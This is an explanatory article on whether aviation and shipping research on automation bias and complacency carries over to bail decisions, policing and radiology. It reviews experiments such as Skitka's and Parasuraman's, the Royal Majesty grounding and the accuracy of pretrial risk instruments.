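# Do findings about human trust in automation from aviation and shipping hold for courts, police work and medicine?

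## What does it mean for an automation experiment to transfer to another profession?

Decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, a score or a warning and leaves the decision to that person. In some courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receives a score from a risk assessment instrument, a statistical tool that estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. A radiologist may see a suggested diagnosis beside the scan. A decision that departs from the software's recommendation is called an override.

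Advice to courts and hospitals on how people use automated tools often cites studies of pilots, largely for historical reasons. Human factors, the branch of psychology that studies people working with machines, began with aviation and later expanded to ship steering, driving and the control of industrial plants. When risk scores and diagnostic software spread, researchers could draw on decades of work on operators at instrument panels. Whether a finding about a pilot watching a display holds for a judge reading a score is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on what "holds" means.

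### What people do with automated advice

Automation bias means following an automated cue, or the lack of one, when other available information shows it to be wrong. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app into a closed road past a sign announcing the closure. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a driver reverses into a post that is plainly visible in the mirror because the parking sensor did not beep. Both errors show bias because the drivers could have seen the sign and the post, whereas a driver who had no way of knowing about the closure would not have shown bias by following the app.

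Automation complacency occurs when people monitor a system too little because they believe it is reliable. For example, a writer might stop rereading letters after a spell-checker has caught every mistake for months. Complacency can continue for a long time without causing an error, so it is hard to detect from outcomes alone.

People also err in the other direction, by rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that would have improved their decision. This is called algorithm aversion. A commuter shows it by abandoning a route planner after one bad traffic jam, even though its routes are better than the commuter's own on most days. Researchers disagree on how widely to apply the term. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some scholars use it only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others include any disapproval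 of an algorithm that might be superior. The difference matters for courts, because a judge who sensibly ignores a poor risk score is averse under the looser definition but not under the stricter one.

In the best-known experiments on the subject, Dietvorst and colleagues used forecasting tasks and paid participants for accuracy. The main result, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a roadmap for forensic examiners, was that people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster. This happened even in a task where the human forecasters produced nearly twice as much error.

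Trust and reliance are easy to run together. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well, and initial trust is the trust a person has before any experience of its performance. Someone may say that she trusts a weather app and still carry an umbrella on every day it forecasts sun. Reliance is the change in a person's decision that the advice causes. For numerical judgments, researchers can express it as a fraction:

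reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A traveller expects a journey to take 40 minutes, sees an app's estimate of 55 and settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 15 minutes towards the app's estimate, so her reliance is two thirds. Her companion, who expected 55 minutes from the start, agrees with the app but has not relied on it. For a yes-or-no decision such as bail, reliance is the difference between how often a judge detains defendants when given a risk score and how often the same judge would detain them without it. Court records showing that decisions usually match the scores do not show how much judges rely on them, because both are based partly on the same criminal history.

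People can rely too much or too little on similar tools. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, finds that people rely too heavily on deficient systems but also underuse helpful ones, because the systems are opaque, because people want to keep their autonomy or because they distrust the institution behind the system. The survey finds that neither aversion to AI nor appreciation of it alone explains the evidence.

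### Two meanings of ecological validity

Much of the vocabulary for discussing transfer goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He held that when people cannot observe something, they judge it from cues that accompany it only some of the time. He used the term "ecological validity" for how informative a cue is, which he measured as the correlation between the cue and the thing it indicates.

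*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) illustrates the idea with a bail hearing. The judge must use cues such as community ties and the seriousness of the charge to predict whether the defendant will abscond. Community ties may be the better predictor, yet some defendants with a permanent home abscond and some without one come back. To illustrate the measure with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 100 released defendants have no fixed address, and that 8 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 miss court. The correlation between having no fixed address and missing court is then about 0.33, so the cue is useful but far from decisive.

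Brunswik drew a rule for experimenters from this picture, which he called representative design. If people adapt to the cues around them, an experiment should sample situations, as well as people, from the environment where its author will apply the results. Dhami and colleagues describe one of his own studies, in which an experimenter followed a student through her ordinary day over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, 180 times in total. Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed* describes a case closer to professional judgment. Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, showed 21 highway engineers videotapes from a car driving on 40 different highways and compared their safety ratings with each road's accident statistics. The engineers were generally accurate. Because Hammond used many roads as well as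 many engineers, he had some basis for conclusions about the task of judging roads as well as about the engineers.

Most experiments lack that second sample, the sample of situations. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, repeats Brunswik's charge that psychologists have a "double standard" because they insist on a proper sample of participants and then generalise freely from one or two situations. He cites studies in which up to several hundred people judged the character of a single person, and the researchers then reported on how well people judge others in general. An automation experiment with 100 participants and one simulated engine failure has the same weakness. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, has a chapter on "ecological overgeneralization" in the history of psychology. According to the book's preface, full representative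 design is a formidable task in practice. Hammond thought recordings and simulation were making it easier, and his examples included aviation instruments and medical displays. He saw no way to overcome the other common objection, which comes from experimenters who only want to test a hypothesis under chosen conditions, not to generalise. That objection is reasonable in basic research, but anyone who cites the experiment in guidance for judges is generalising from it and so cannot make it.

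Most researchers now use "ecological validity" in a different sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as the degree to which a research context is indicative of, or generalises to, real-world environments. For an experiment, this means how well its task, people and setting represent the situation to which someone applies its result. Hammond objected strongly to the change. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) quotes his blunt remark: "There is, of course, no such thing as a 'real-world.'" In his account, people began using the phrase loosely in the 1970s and came to confuse a precise measure of a cue with what Brunswik had already named representative design. He also thought the new usage encouraged empty claims, since an author could call a study "ecologically valid" because it somehow resembled real life.

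Hammond has lost the argument over the term "ecological validity", though perhaps that matters little. The encyclopedia entry notes that ideas evolve and that a changed meaning is not in itself a fault, but it also repeats the concern that researchers use the term as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, defends both meanings and connects them by arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment.

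That connection is especially useful for decision support, because automated advice is itself a cue. Its ecological validity in Brunswik's sense is its accuracy, for instance how closely a risk score correlates with what defendants go on to do. If the automation in a simulator were right in 95 of 100 trials and the score in a court were right in 65 of 100 cases, always following the advice would work well in the simulator but poorly in the court. People with feedback from both would presumably learn to treat them differently. An experiment that doesn't match the accuracy of the court's score is therefore a bad model of the court, even if it takes place in a courtroom.

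### When a result transfers

External validity is the broader question of whether a result holds for people, settings, tasks or times other than those studied. A study can have external validity without ecological validity in the modern sense, or the reverse. A study of one hospital's radiologists at their own workstations represents that hospital very well, but its result may not hold at another hospital. Conversely, a laboratory task that resembles no real job may reveal a limit of human attention that is present in every setting.

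How realistic an experiment looks is a weaker guide than either. A mock courtroom can have robes and a raised bench but use case files that combine age, charge and criminal record in proportions no real court would see. A random sample of last year's cases, shown on a plain screen, keeps the real proportions. Leaving out a realistic feature is a problem only if its absence changes how people respond to the advice.

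Simple arithmetic shows what can go wrong and what a researcher can repair. Suppose that advice changes 30 percent of decisions under heavy time pressure and 10 percent without it. An experiment that puts 80 percent of its trials under pressure will find an average effect of 26 percent. In a court where only one hearing in ten is that rushed, the same people would change 12 percent of their decisions. In general, if τ(z) is the effect of advice under condition z, and P(z) is the share of cases in the target setting where that condition holds, the effect to expect there is

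Σ P(z) · τ(z), summed over all conditions z.

The correction works if τ(z) is the same in both settings and the experiment included every condition that matters. Experiments often omit some of these conditions. For example, a flight simulator experiment has no opposing lawyer to challenge the automated reading, so we cannot learn how such a challenge affects a judge's reliance on automation by reweighting the simulator data.

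Some claims of transfer are also stronger than others and need more evidence. It takes little evidence to say that some judges will sometimes follow a wrong score, but much more to say how often they will, or that a remedy tested on pilots will also work on judges. Writers on automation do not always distinguish between these claims.

Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the specific context they study instead of appealing to the "real world". In their own field, social attention, they prefer terms such as "cake-baking attention" and "waiting-room attention" to "real-world attention". The equivalent here would be a magistrate deciding bail in a few minutes with a score for missed court dates, or a radiologist reading screening mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. Once the target setting is described in that detail, researchers can check an experiment against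 it.

### Do machine-learning tools change the picture?

In 2019 John Zerilli and several co-authors applied decades of human-factors research to algorithmic tools in courts and public agencies. The research they cited, from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial process control, had found that operators grew complacent around highly reliable systems, experts as much as novices and largely regardless of training. They saw no reason to expect less complacency with machine-learning decision support than with other automation, and they based design recommendations on the parallel. However, they limited the danger to tools that are very reliable but imperfect. They thought recidivism scores were not yet reliable enough to pose it, and worried that complacency would develop as the scores improved.

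Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, review research on teams of people and AI and place users' attitudes on a spectrum from "opposition" (extreme algorithm aversion or distrust) to "loafing" (extreme complacency or automation bias). The ideal midpoint is "algorithmic vigilance". They suggest that telling users how confident the system is and how well it performs, or shifting tasks between person and machine as conditions change, may do more for vigilance than explaining an algorithm's output. Both extremes do damage in their view, but they expect efforts to curb aversion to matter more in the longer term. They also ask researchers to pay attention to the ecological validity of results in the field.

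The term "loafing" comes from social psychology, where it describes people who make less effort in a group than they would alone. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo, Weller and Bhatt, applies it to people who follow machine recommendations mindlessly because they are reluctant to analyze them.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other. The 2019 argument is that, until there is evidence about judges, we should assume they resemble other people who work with reliable machines. That is a reasonable default, since judges and pilots share the same limits of attention, but direct evidence from a profession should replace it. The call for ecological validity is in effect a request for that evidence. The spectrum also needs some caution, because a judge who accepts half of the good recommendations and half of the bad ones would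 land near its middle on average without being vigilant. A study therefore has to measure responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Two gaps

Asking whether an automation experiment transfers combines two questions. The first is whether findings from one profession, such as flying, hold in another, such as judging. The second is whether laboratory findings hold in daily practice within a single profession. A reader study, in which clinicians interpret a prepared set of images outside ordinary practice, tests the right profession but may still mislead, because the participants know they are in a study and no patient is waiting for the result. Using students instead of trained staff makes the experiment even less like daily practice.

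| Evidence | Situation to which someone applies it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots in a simulator | Airline pilots in flight | Laboratory to practice |
| Radiologists in a reader study | Radiologists on an ordinary shift | Laboratory to practice |
| Pilots' use of automation on real flights | Judges' use of risk scores in court | Profession to profession |
| Students doing a simplified flying task | Judges' use of risk scores in court | Both |

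Researchers also apply findings from medicine to other fields. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, researchers extend a warning about blind spots from their earlier study in a digital medicine journal to aviation and nuclear energy.

The gap between professions and the gap between experiments and real work call for different research. Experiments with judges can narrow the first, but only observation of judges at work can show whether they behave in court as they did in the experiment. When a prediction crosses both gaps and fails, the failure is also hard to explain. If students in a flying task defer to automation and judges in court do not, the cause could be the profession, the artificial setting or the students' inexperience, and the comparison cannot show which.

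## What did the aviation and shipping studies find, and who took part?

Two research teams did most of the founding work in the 1990s. One, at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied what people do when an automated aid gives them wrong advice or fails to warn them. The other, at the Catholic University of America, studied how well people notice when an automated system misses something. Both teams wanted to make cockpits safer, but most of the people they tested were not pilots.

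### Professional pilots in simulators

In the earliest of these experiments, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, put professional crews in a simulator with an engine fire and gave them conflicting signs about two damaged engines. An electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's state automatically indicated that the crew should shut down the first engine, but the engine instruments showed that this engine was recovering and that the second was in worse condition. Three quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the first engine, compared with one quarter of the crews with a traditional paper checklist.

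Some crews made the mistake with paper too, and working through the steps from memory also encouraged it. The researchers concluded that making a procedure more automatic, whether through computers or memory, discourages crews from gathering information. However, the comparison rests on a single emergency, the weakness Hammond complained of.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. In simulated flights, the pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures that came without warning. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down. Pilots were also likely, when describing their decisions afterwards, to "remember" signs of trouble they had expected but that had never appeared. A pilot's own account is therefore weak evidence that he checked the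 instruments before acting.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming in flight, with or without an automated decision aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses. When the aid was right, pilots made considerably more correct decisions with it than without it. When it was wrong, they did worse than unaided pilots, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was.

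### Students at a simplified flight task

A pilot who misses a failure with an automated aid might have missed it without one, so none of this proves that automation makes people less vigilant. Testing whether it does requires a comparison group that does the same task unaided. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes such an experiment with 80 undergraduates, who took part for course credit.

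The students flew eight simulated flights on a personal computer, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

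On the six events where the aid was silent, students without it missed an average of 0.18, while students with it missed 2.44. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for unaided students, because the aid improved performance on ordinary events by more than it reduced performance on the events where it was silent or wrong.

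The students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. It announced 94 percent of events correctly, but they put the figure at about 81 percent. They followed it more than their own opinion of it justified, which illustrates why trust and reliance need separate measures. Commission errors were more common among students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66) and less common among those who thought it had often given wrong instructions (−0.44). The students answered these questions after the task, so their answers may partly reflect how they had already behaved.

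### Monitoring a system that sometimes fails

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues at Catholic University gave 24 adults aged 19 to 43 a related set of tasks, but made the automation silent. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four meters for malfunctions. The software detected and corrected most of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. When it failed to, the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

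For some participants, the software consistently caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions per block (87.5 percent) or 9 of the 16 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched off the software's detection for the last two blocks.

The two groups' detection of software failures did not differ significantly in the first block, but it did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, participants whose software varied in reliability detected more than 80 percent of its failures, while detection stayed low in the group whose software had constant reliability. When the software stopped working completely, the constant group improved but still detected a smaller share of failures than the variable group.

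Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published this work together with a second experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 participants in total. On average, participants detected about 82 percent of failures when reliability varied and 33 percent when it was constant, and the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants had only the meters to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. People could do the monitoring, but they did it badly when they also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel.

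Before the experiment, the researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the meters would be automated, but also to catch whatever the software missed. Both groups heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between the groups. They may well explain part of the constant group's low detection rate, since participants who neglected the meters were doing roughly what the researchers had asked.

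### How complacency develops

In the usual explanation, an operator who sees the software correct one fault after another comes to expect that it will correct the next. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that grows stronger each time the device behaves in the same way.

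The operator also has other tasks, such as steering, where the target drifts off centre within seconds if nobody corrects it. A glance at an automated meter usually reveals nothing, so the operator gradually looks at the meters less often, without necessarily deciding to, which does no harm as long as the software works.

When the software fails, the fault may begin and end between two checks of the meters. In the 1992 experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds, so an operator who looked at the meters every ten seconds would see every fault, but one who looked every 30 seconds would see only about a third of them. Missed faults then corrected themselves, so a participant who was looking elsewhere might never learn of them. That lack of feedback helps to explain why complacency can last.

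Another experiment in the same paper, with a separate group of 24 young adults, suggests how loosely people supervise automated tasks. After some of the blocks, the researchers asked what irregularities participants had noticed in whichever task the software was doing. Participants reported half of the irregularities in automated steering, 40 percent of those on the meters and 25 percent of those in fuel management. However, automating one task improved performance on some of the others, though this benefit faded with practice.

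However, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an operator who divides attention optimally among several displays will still miss some events. On this view, researchers should compare how often people check a system with how often people ought to check it, given how often it fails and how serious its failures are. The 1992 and 1993 experiments measured whether people detected failures, not how often they checked the system, so their results cannot fully rule out this objection.

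### Why lower reliability tends to improve detection

People have more reason to check automation that often fails. If there are 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, software that catches 56.25 percent of them misses one about every 86 seconds. At 87.5 percent it misses one every five minutes, and at 99 percent about one an hour. An operator who checked equally often in all three cases would find almost nothing at 99 percent. Frequent failures also remind people that the automation can fail, and Manzey and colleagues found that an automation failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a good experience did.

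In the founding experiment, participants whose software always caught 56.25 percent of malfunctions were no better at detecting its failures than those whose software always caught 87.5 percent. People stayed alert only when the software changed between the two levels. The subgroups were small, so a real difference could have gone undetected, and detection did fall as reliability rose when May, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a wider range of reliability in another experiment in 1993. Still, software that missed nearly half of all malfunctions was enough to produce complacency in the laboratory. This fits poorly with the view that complacency is a danger only with very reliable tools, a view Zerilli and his co-authors applied to recidivism scores.

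A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed malfunctions either. Suppose, with invented detection rates, that an operator catches 80 percent of the less reliable software's malfunctions and 30 percent of the more reliable software's. She would miss 1.4 malfunctions per block with either one, because the first has seven per block and the second has two. Making automation less reliable to keep operators alert therefore reduces missed malfunctions only if detection improves a great deal.

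Newer evidence from pilots further qualifies the link between trust and reliance on automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, on a later version of the tasks that Parasuraman's team had used. The aviators could switch on automation for any of four tasks. It was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others, but they used it about equally in both conditions. Neither their general attitude to automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high, and more likely to switch it on unprompted for steering and resource management than for the other tasks.

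This is not a failed replication, because Ranes and colleagues measured how long the automation was running, not whether the aviators noticed its errors. Each trial also lasted only about five minutes, while complacency took 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 study. With 17 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of reliability. It does suggest that asking professionals how much they trust a system is a poor way to predict whether they will use it.

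The type of error probably matters as well as the number, since a system that is 90 percent reliable can fail mostly by raising false alarms or mostly by missing real problems. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines how an aid's pattern of errors affects people's trust in it and dependence on it, using a simulated task in which participants keep drones from colliding.

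### Accountability, crews and training

People who drift into relying on automation might stay attentive if they have to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation-related errors than others. Holding students accountable for a narrower part of the job, such as steering, did not reduce these errors.

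Mosier and colleagues also made some of their professional pilots accountable, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. But the researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experimenters' instructions may also have added little because pilots already had a strong sense of responsibility.

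Cockpits normally have two people in them, but *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that having a second person did not reduce errors. According to the NASA report on the experiment, 144 students flew the simplified task either alone or in pairs. They made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each, and working in a pair did not significantly change either figure.

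That result is surprising. An average of 1.85 misses out of six is a miss rate of about 31 percent. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, both would miss the same event less than 10 percent of the time, and a pair would make about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. The pairs evidently did not monitor independently. One reason may be social loafing. A simpler possible reason is that the experimenters gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems to work through while they monitored, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka also mentions a NASA simulator study in which pairs of real pilots still showed automation bias, though that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

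In the same experiment, the researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and a second group that they must. They also required a third group to check, and explained to them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. None of the briefings reduced omission errors, and displaying the word "Verify" beside every message had no effect on either kind of error.

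The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense because a wrong instruction gives the user something to check, and a briefing can remind her to check it. When the aid is silent, nothing on the screen reminds her of the briefing. Commission errors did fall, but students given explicit warnings still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

Letting people see automation fail may make them check it more carefully than telling them that it can. Manzey and colleagues review two studies from 2008 in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Between 21 and 75 percent of participants, depending on the study, acted on a wrong diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail.

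However, checking did not always prevent errors. In the researchers' own experiments, the first with 56 engineering students, participants had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers could tell who had checked what. Some errors came from skipping the checks. In other cases, the participant opened the relevant reading but either discounted it or seemed not to take it in, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing". A rule requiring users to open the supporting evidence would prevent only the first kind of error.

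### Experts and novices

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the most cited summary of this work. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention, that it occurs in both naive and expert participants, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and wrote that training and instructions cannot prevent it. They explain both problems as overlapping failures of attention.

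Both experts and novices made errors in the experiments described here, but the results do not show whether they did so equally often. Estimating the difference would require testing both groups on the same task with the same failures, which these experiments did not do. The pilots faced realistic emergencies in flight simulators and the students faced moving gauges on a desktop screen, so their error rates are not comparable. Zerilli and his co-authors wrote that complacency affects experts as much as novices, which is a stronger claim than the one in the 2010 review.

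The statement that automation bias "cannot be prevented" by training is accurate if it means that no training has eliminated the bias. Using it as a reason for a court or hospital to skip training would be misleading, because the briefing in Skitka's experiment reduced commission errors by about a third, and experiencing failures led participants in the life-support studies to check more.

### Ships

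The best-known evidence from shipping is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty on 10 June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board when it hit a shoal near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna had come loose soon after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without allowing for wind and current. The receiver sounded a brief alarm and showed a small code on its display.

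The autopilot steered by this estimate for more than 30 hours. The officers followed the ship's progress on a display that used the same faulty position, and did not check it against the independent radio-navigation system on board. As the ship neared the coast, one officer mistook a radar echo for the buoy he was expecting. Another did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Nobody was injured. The Board blamed overreliance on the automated bridge, but it also blamed the company's training and the design of the equipment.

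The sequence closely matches the laboratory account of complacency. The system had worked well, it failed with almost no warning, and nobody used the independent information available. It became an example of what Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 article on how people use automation, call misuse, which is overreliance that leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. An accident report cannot show how common such misuse is, because investigators study the ship that ran aground, not the many others whose officers noticed a loose cable in time. It also cannot separate the effect of automation from that of everything else that was wrong on the bridge. For example, naval engineers have attributed the later grounding of the cargo ship Priscilla to complacency, but they also list fatigue, boredom and a failure to use the navigation aids available.

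Research on ships' officers provides more direct evidence. Pazouki, Forbes and colleagues (2018) studied what happens on a ship's bridge when automation such as the autopilot fails or behaves unexpectedly, in *Investigation on the impact of human-automation interaction in maritime operations*. They link even basic automation to poorer awareness of the ship's situation and to more automation bias and complacency. Other maritime projects put navigators and traffic controllers in full bridge simulators but rely mainly on interviews and questionnaires. These record how mariners expect decision support to affect their work, which may differ from what they do when the system gives them a wrong position.

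The claim that overreliance has put ships aground is based on accident reports, and much of what is known about mariners' attitudes comes from interviews and surveys. Shipping has no series of controlled experiments like the aviation studies in which students faced the same failures with and without an aid. When writers cite "aviation and shipping" as evidence of how often people follow faulty automation, the numbers nearly always come from aviation.

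### Who was tested

Those numbers come largely from people who are not pilots. Skitka's two experiments involved 224 students, and a later experiment by Singh, Tiwari and Singh on training, reliability and workload used 120 non-pilots. The professional samples in the table are much smaller, and the army aviators worked on a desktop task set instead of in a realistic cockpit.

| Study | Who took part | What they did | How the automation erred |
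|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1992 | Professional flight crews | Handled an engine emergency in a simulator | Pointed to the wrong engine |
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | 25 professional pilots | Flew simulated flights | Failed silently or reported a false fire |
| Skitka, first experiment | 80 undergraduates | Simplified flight task on a computer | 6 silences and 6 wrong instructions in 100 events |
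| Skitka and colleagues, 2000 | 144 students, alone or in pairs | The same simplified task | 6 silences and 6 wrong instructions |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1993 | 40 people in two experiments | Flight simulation on a computer | Missed 2 or 7 of every 16 malfunctions |
| Singh and colleagues | 120 non-pilots | Flight simulation with several displays | Missed malfunctions, at three levels of reliability |
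| Manzey and colleagues, 2012, first experiment | 56 engineering students | Supervised a simulated life-support system | Gave a wrong diagnosis |
| Ranes and colleagues, 2025 | 17 army aviators | Four flight-related tasks on a computer | 70 or 90 percent reliable |
| Pazouki and colleagues, 2018 | Ships' officers | Dealt with automation faults on the bridge | Failed or behaved unexpectedly |
| Royal Majesty accident report, on the 1995 grounding | The ship's own officers | Sailed from Bermuda towards Boston | Lost the satellite signal and estimated its position |

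## Why might these findings fail to carry over to courts, police work and diagnosis?

In most of the aviation experiments, people monitored a display while doing something else. Deciding bail, searching a car or reading a scan differs from that task in at least eight ways, and each could change how people use advice. Some of these differences would make judges and doctors less likely than the people in the simulators to follow wrong advice, others would make them more likely, and the effect of several is unclear.

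### Watching a display and deciding a case

In the flight tasks, complacency came from divided attention, as people neglected the automated meters to concentrate on steering. A judge cannot neglect a defendant in this way, because cases come up one at a time, each requires a decision, and the score arrives with the file. If complacency requires long, dull monitoring, courts should be fairly safe from it.

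Automation bias does not seem to require multitasking. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested the prevailing view in human factors research that the bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. Of the 890 papers they identified, 40 met their criteria. They found the bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where the advice was hard to verify. They suggest that the bias depends on the mental load of a decision, whether or not that load comes from multitasking. The medical evidence was thin, with only six of the 40 papers coming from health care. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

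Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe how software can mislead someone who is paying full attention. Their example is a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and leaves the radiologist to decide whether to recall the patient. Suppose a radiologist sees a moderately suspicious feature. Working alone, she might recall the patient to be safe. With the program, she may wait to see whether it marks the feature, and let the patient go if it does not. She has considered the feature carefully, but she now wants stronger evidence before acting without a prompt. Alberdi and colleagues found that automation bias could occur even among users who said they mistrusted the tool. Reminding such users to stay alert would not address the cause.

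Professional rules also differ. Pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as genuine and to respond at once, whereas radiologists must judge each prompt on its merits. The immediate compliance that serves pilots well can cause errors in radiology.

### How accurate the advice is

Automation that almost never fails gives its operators little reason to check it, but risk assessment instruments are wrong much more often. Researchers usually measure their performance by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the instrument gave a randomly chosen defendant who missed court or was rearrested a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did neither, with ties counting as half. R Street's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* gives a similar explanation.

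Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is a perfect ranking. If we pair a defendant who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, an instrument in that range ranks the two in the wrong order in 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs.

AUC is different from the share of correct predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending will be right more than 95 percent of the time. Its AUC would be only 0.5, because it gives everyone the same score. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore not directly comparable to the 88 percent of events on which the aid in Skitka's experiment was neither silent nor wrong.

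*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), a review of 11 studies, reported the range of 0.64 to 0.73 and described the instruments' predictive validity as typically "good to excellent". That description may be fair for forecasts of what people will do weeks or months later, but the same result would be very poor for an instrument that measures a current state, such as a fuel gauge.

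Lower accuracy could make judges more careful, since operators tended to catch more failures when automation failed more often, but it could also make them less careful. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which reports an experiment on avoiding ship collisions, describes two opposing effects of making a task harder. The automation makes more errors, and people trust it less if they notice them. But people also find the task harder themselves, and may depend on the automation even where they would have done better alone. The researchers Wickens and Dixon compared this to hanging on to a "concrete life preserver". Predicting whether a stranger will return to court is hard enough for either effect to occur.

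A judge may also be unable to see that a score was wrong. Pilots can recognize a false fire warning because the engine instruments show that nothing is burning. But if a risk assessment tool gives a defendant a 30 percent chance of missing court and the defendant appears, the estimate may still have been right. It can be checked only across a large group of defendants with the same estimate, about 30 percent of whom should miss court. Statisticians call this match between estimated and actual rates calibration, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it. A tool can therefore be wrong often without judges seeing the kind of obvious failures that make operators more careful.

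### What people learn from the outcome

A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine finds out almost immediately, but a judge may wait months to learn how a decision turned out. If the judge detains a defendant, nobody will ever observe whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the decisions themselves determine which outcomes are seen.

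Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and that 105 of the 700, or 15 percent, miss court. A new instrument would also release 700 people, but it would detain 100 of those the judges released and release 100 of those they detained. Court records show that 30 of the first hundred missed court, which the instrument would have prevented. The records can't show how many of the second hundred would have missed court, because they were detained. If all of them would have returned, 75 of the 700 people the instrument released would miss court, or 10.7 percent. If none would have, 175 would, or 25 percent. The instrument could be much better than the judges or much worse, and more records of the same kind would not show which.

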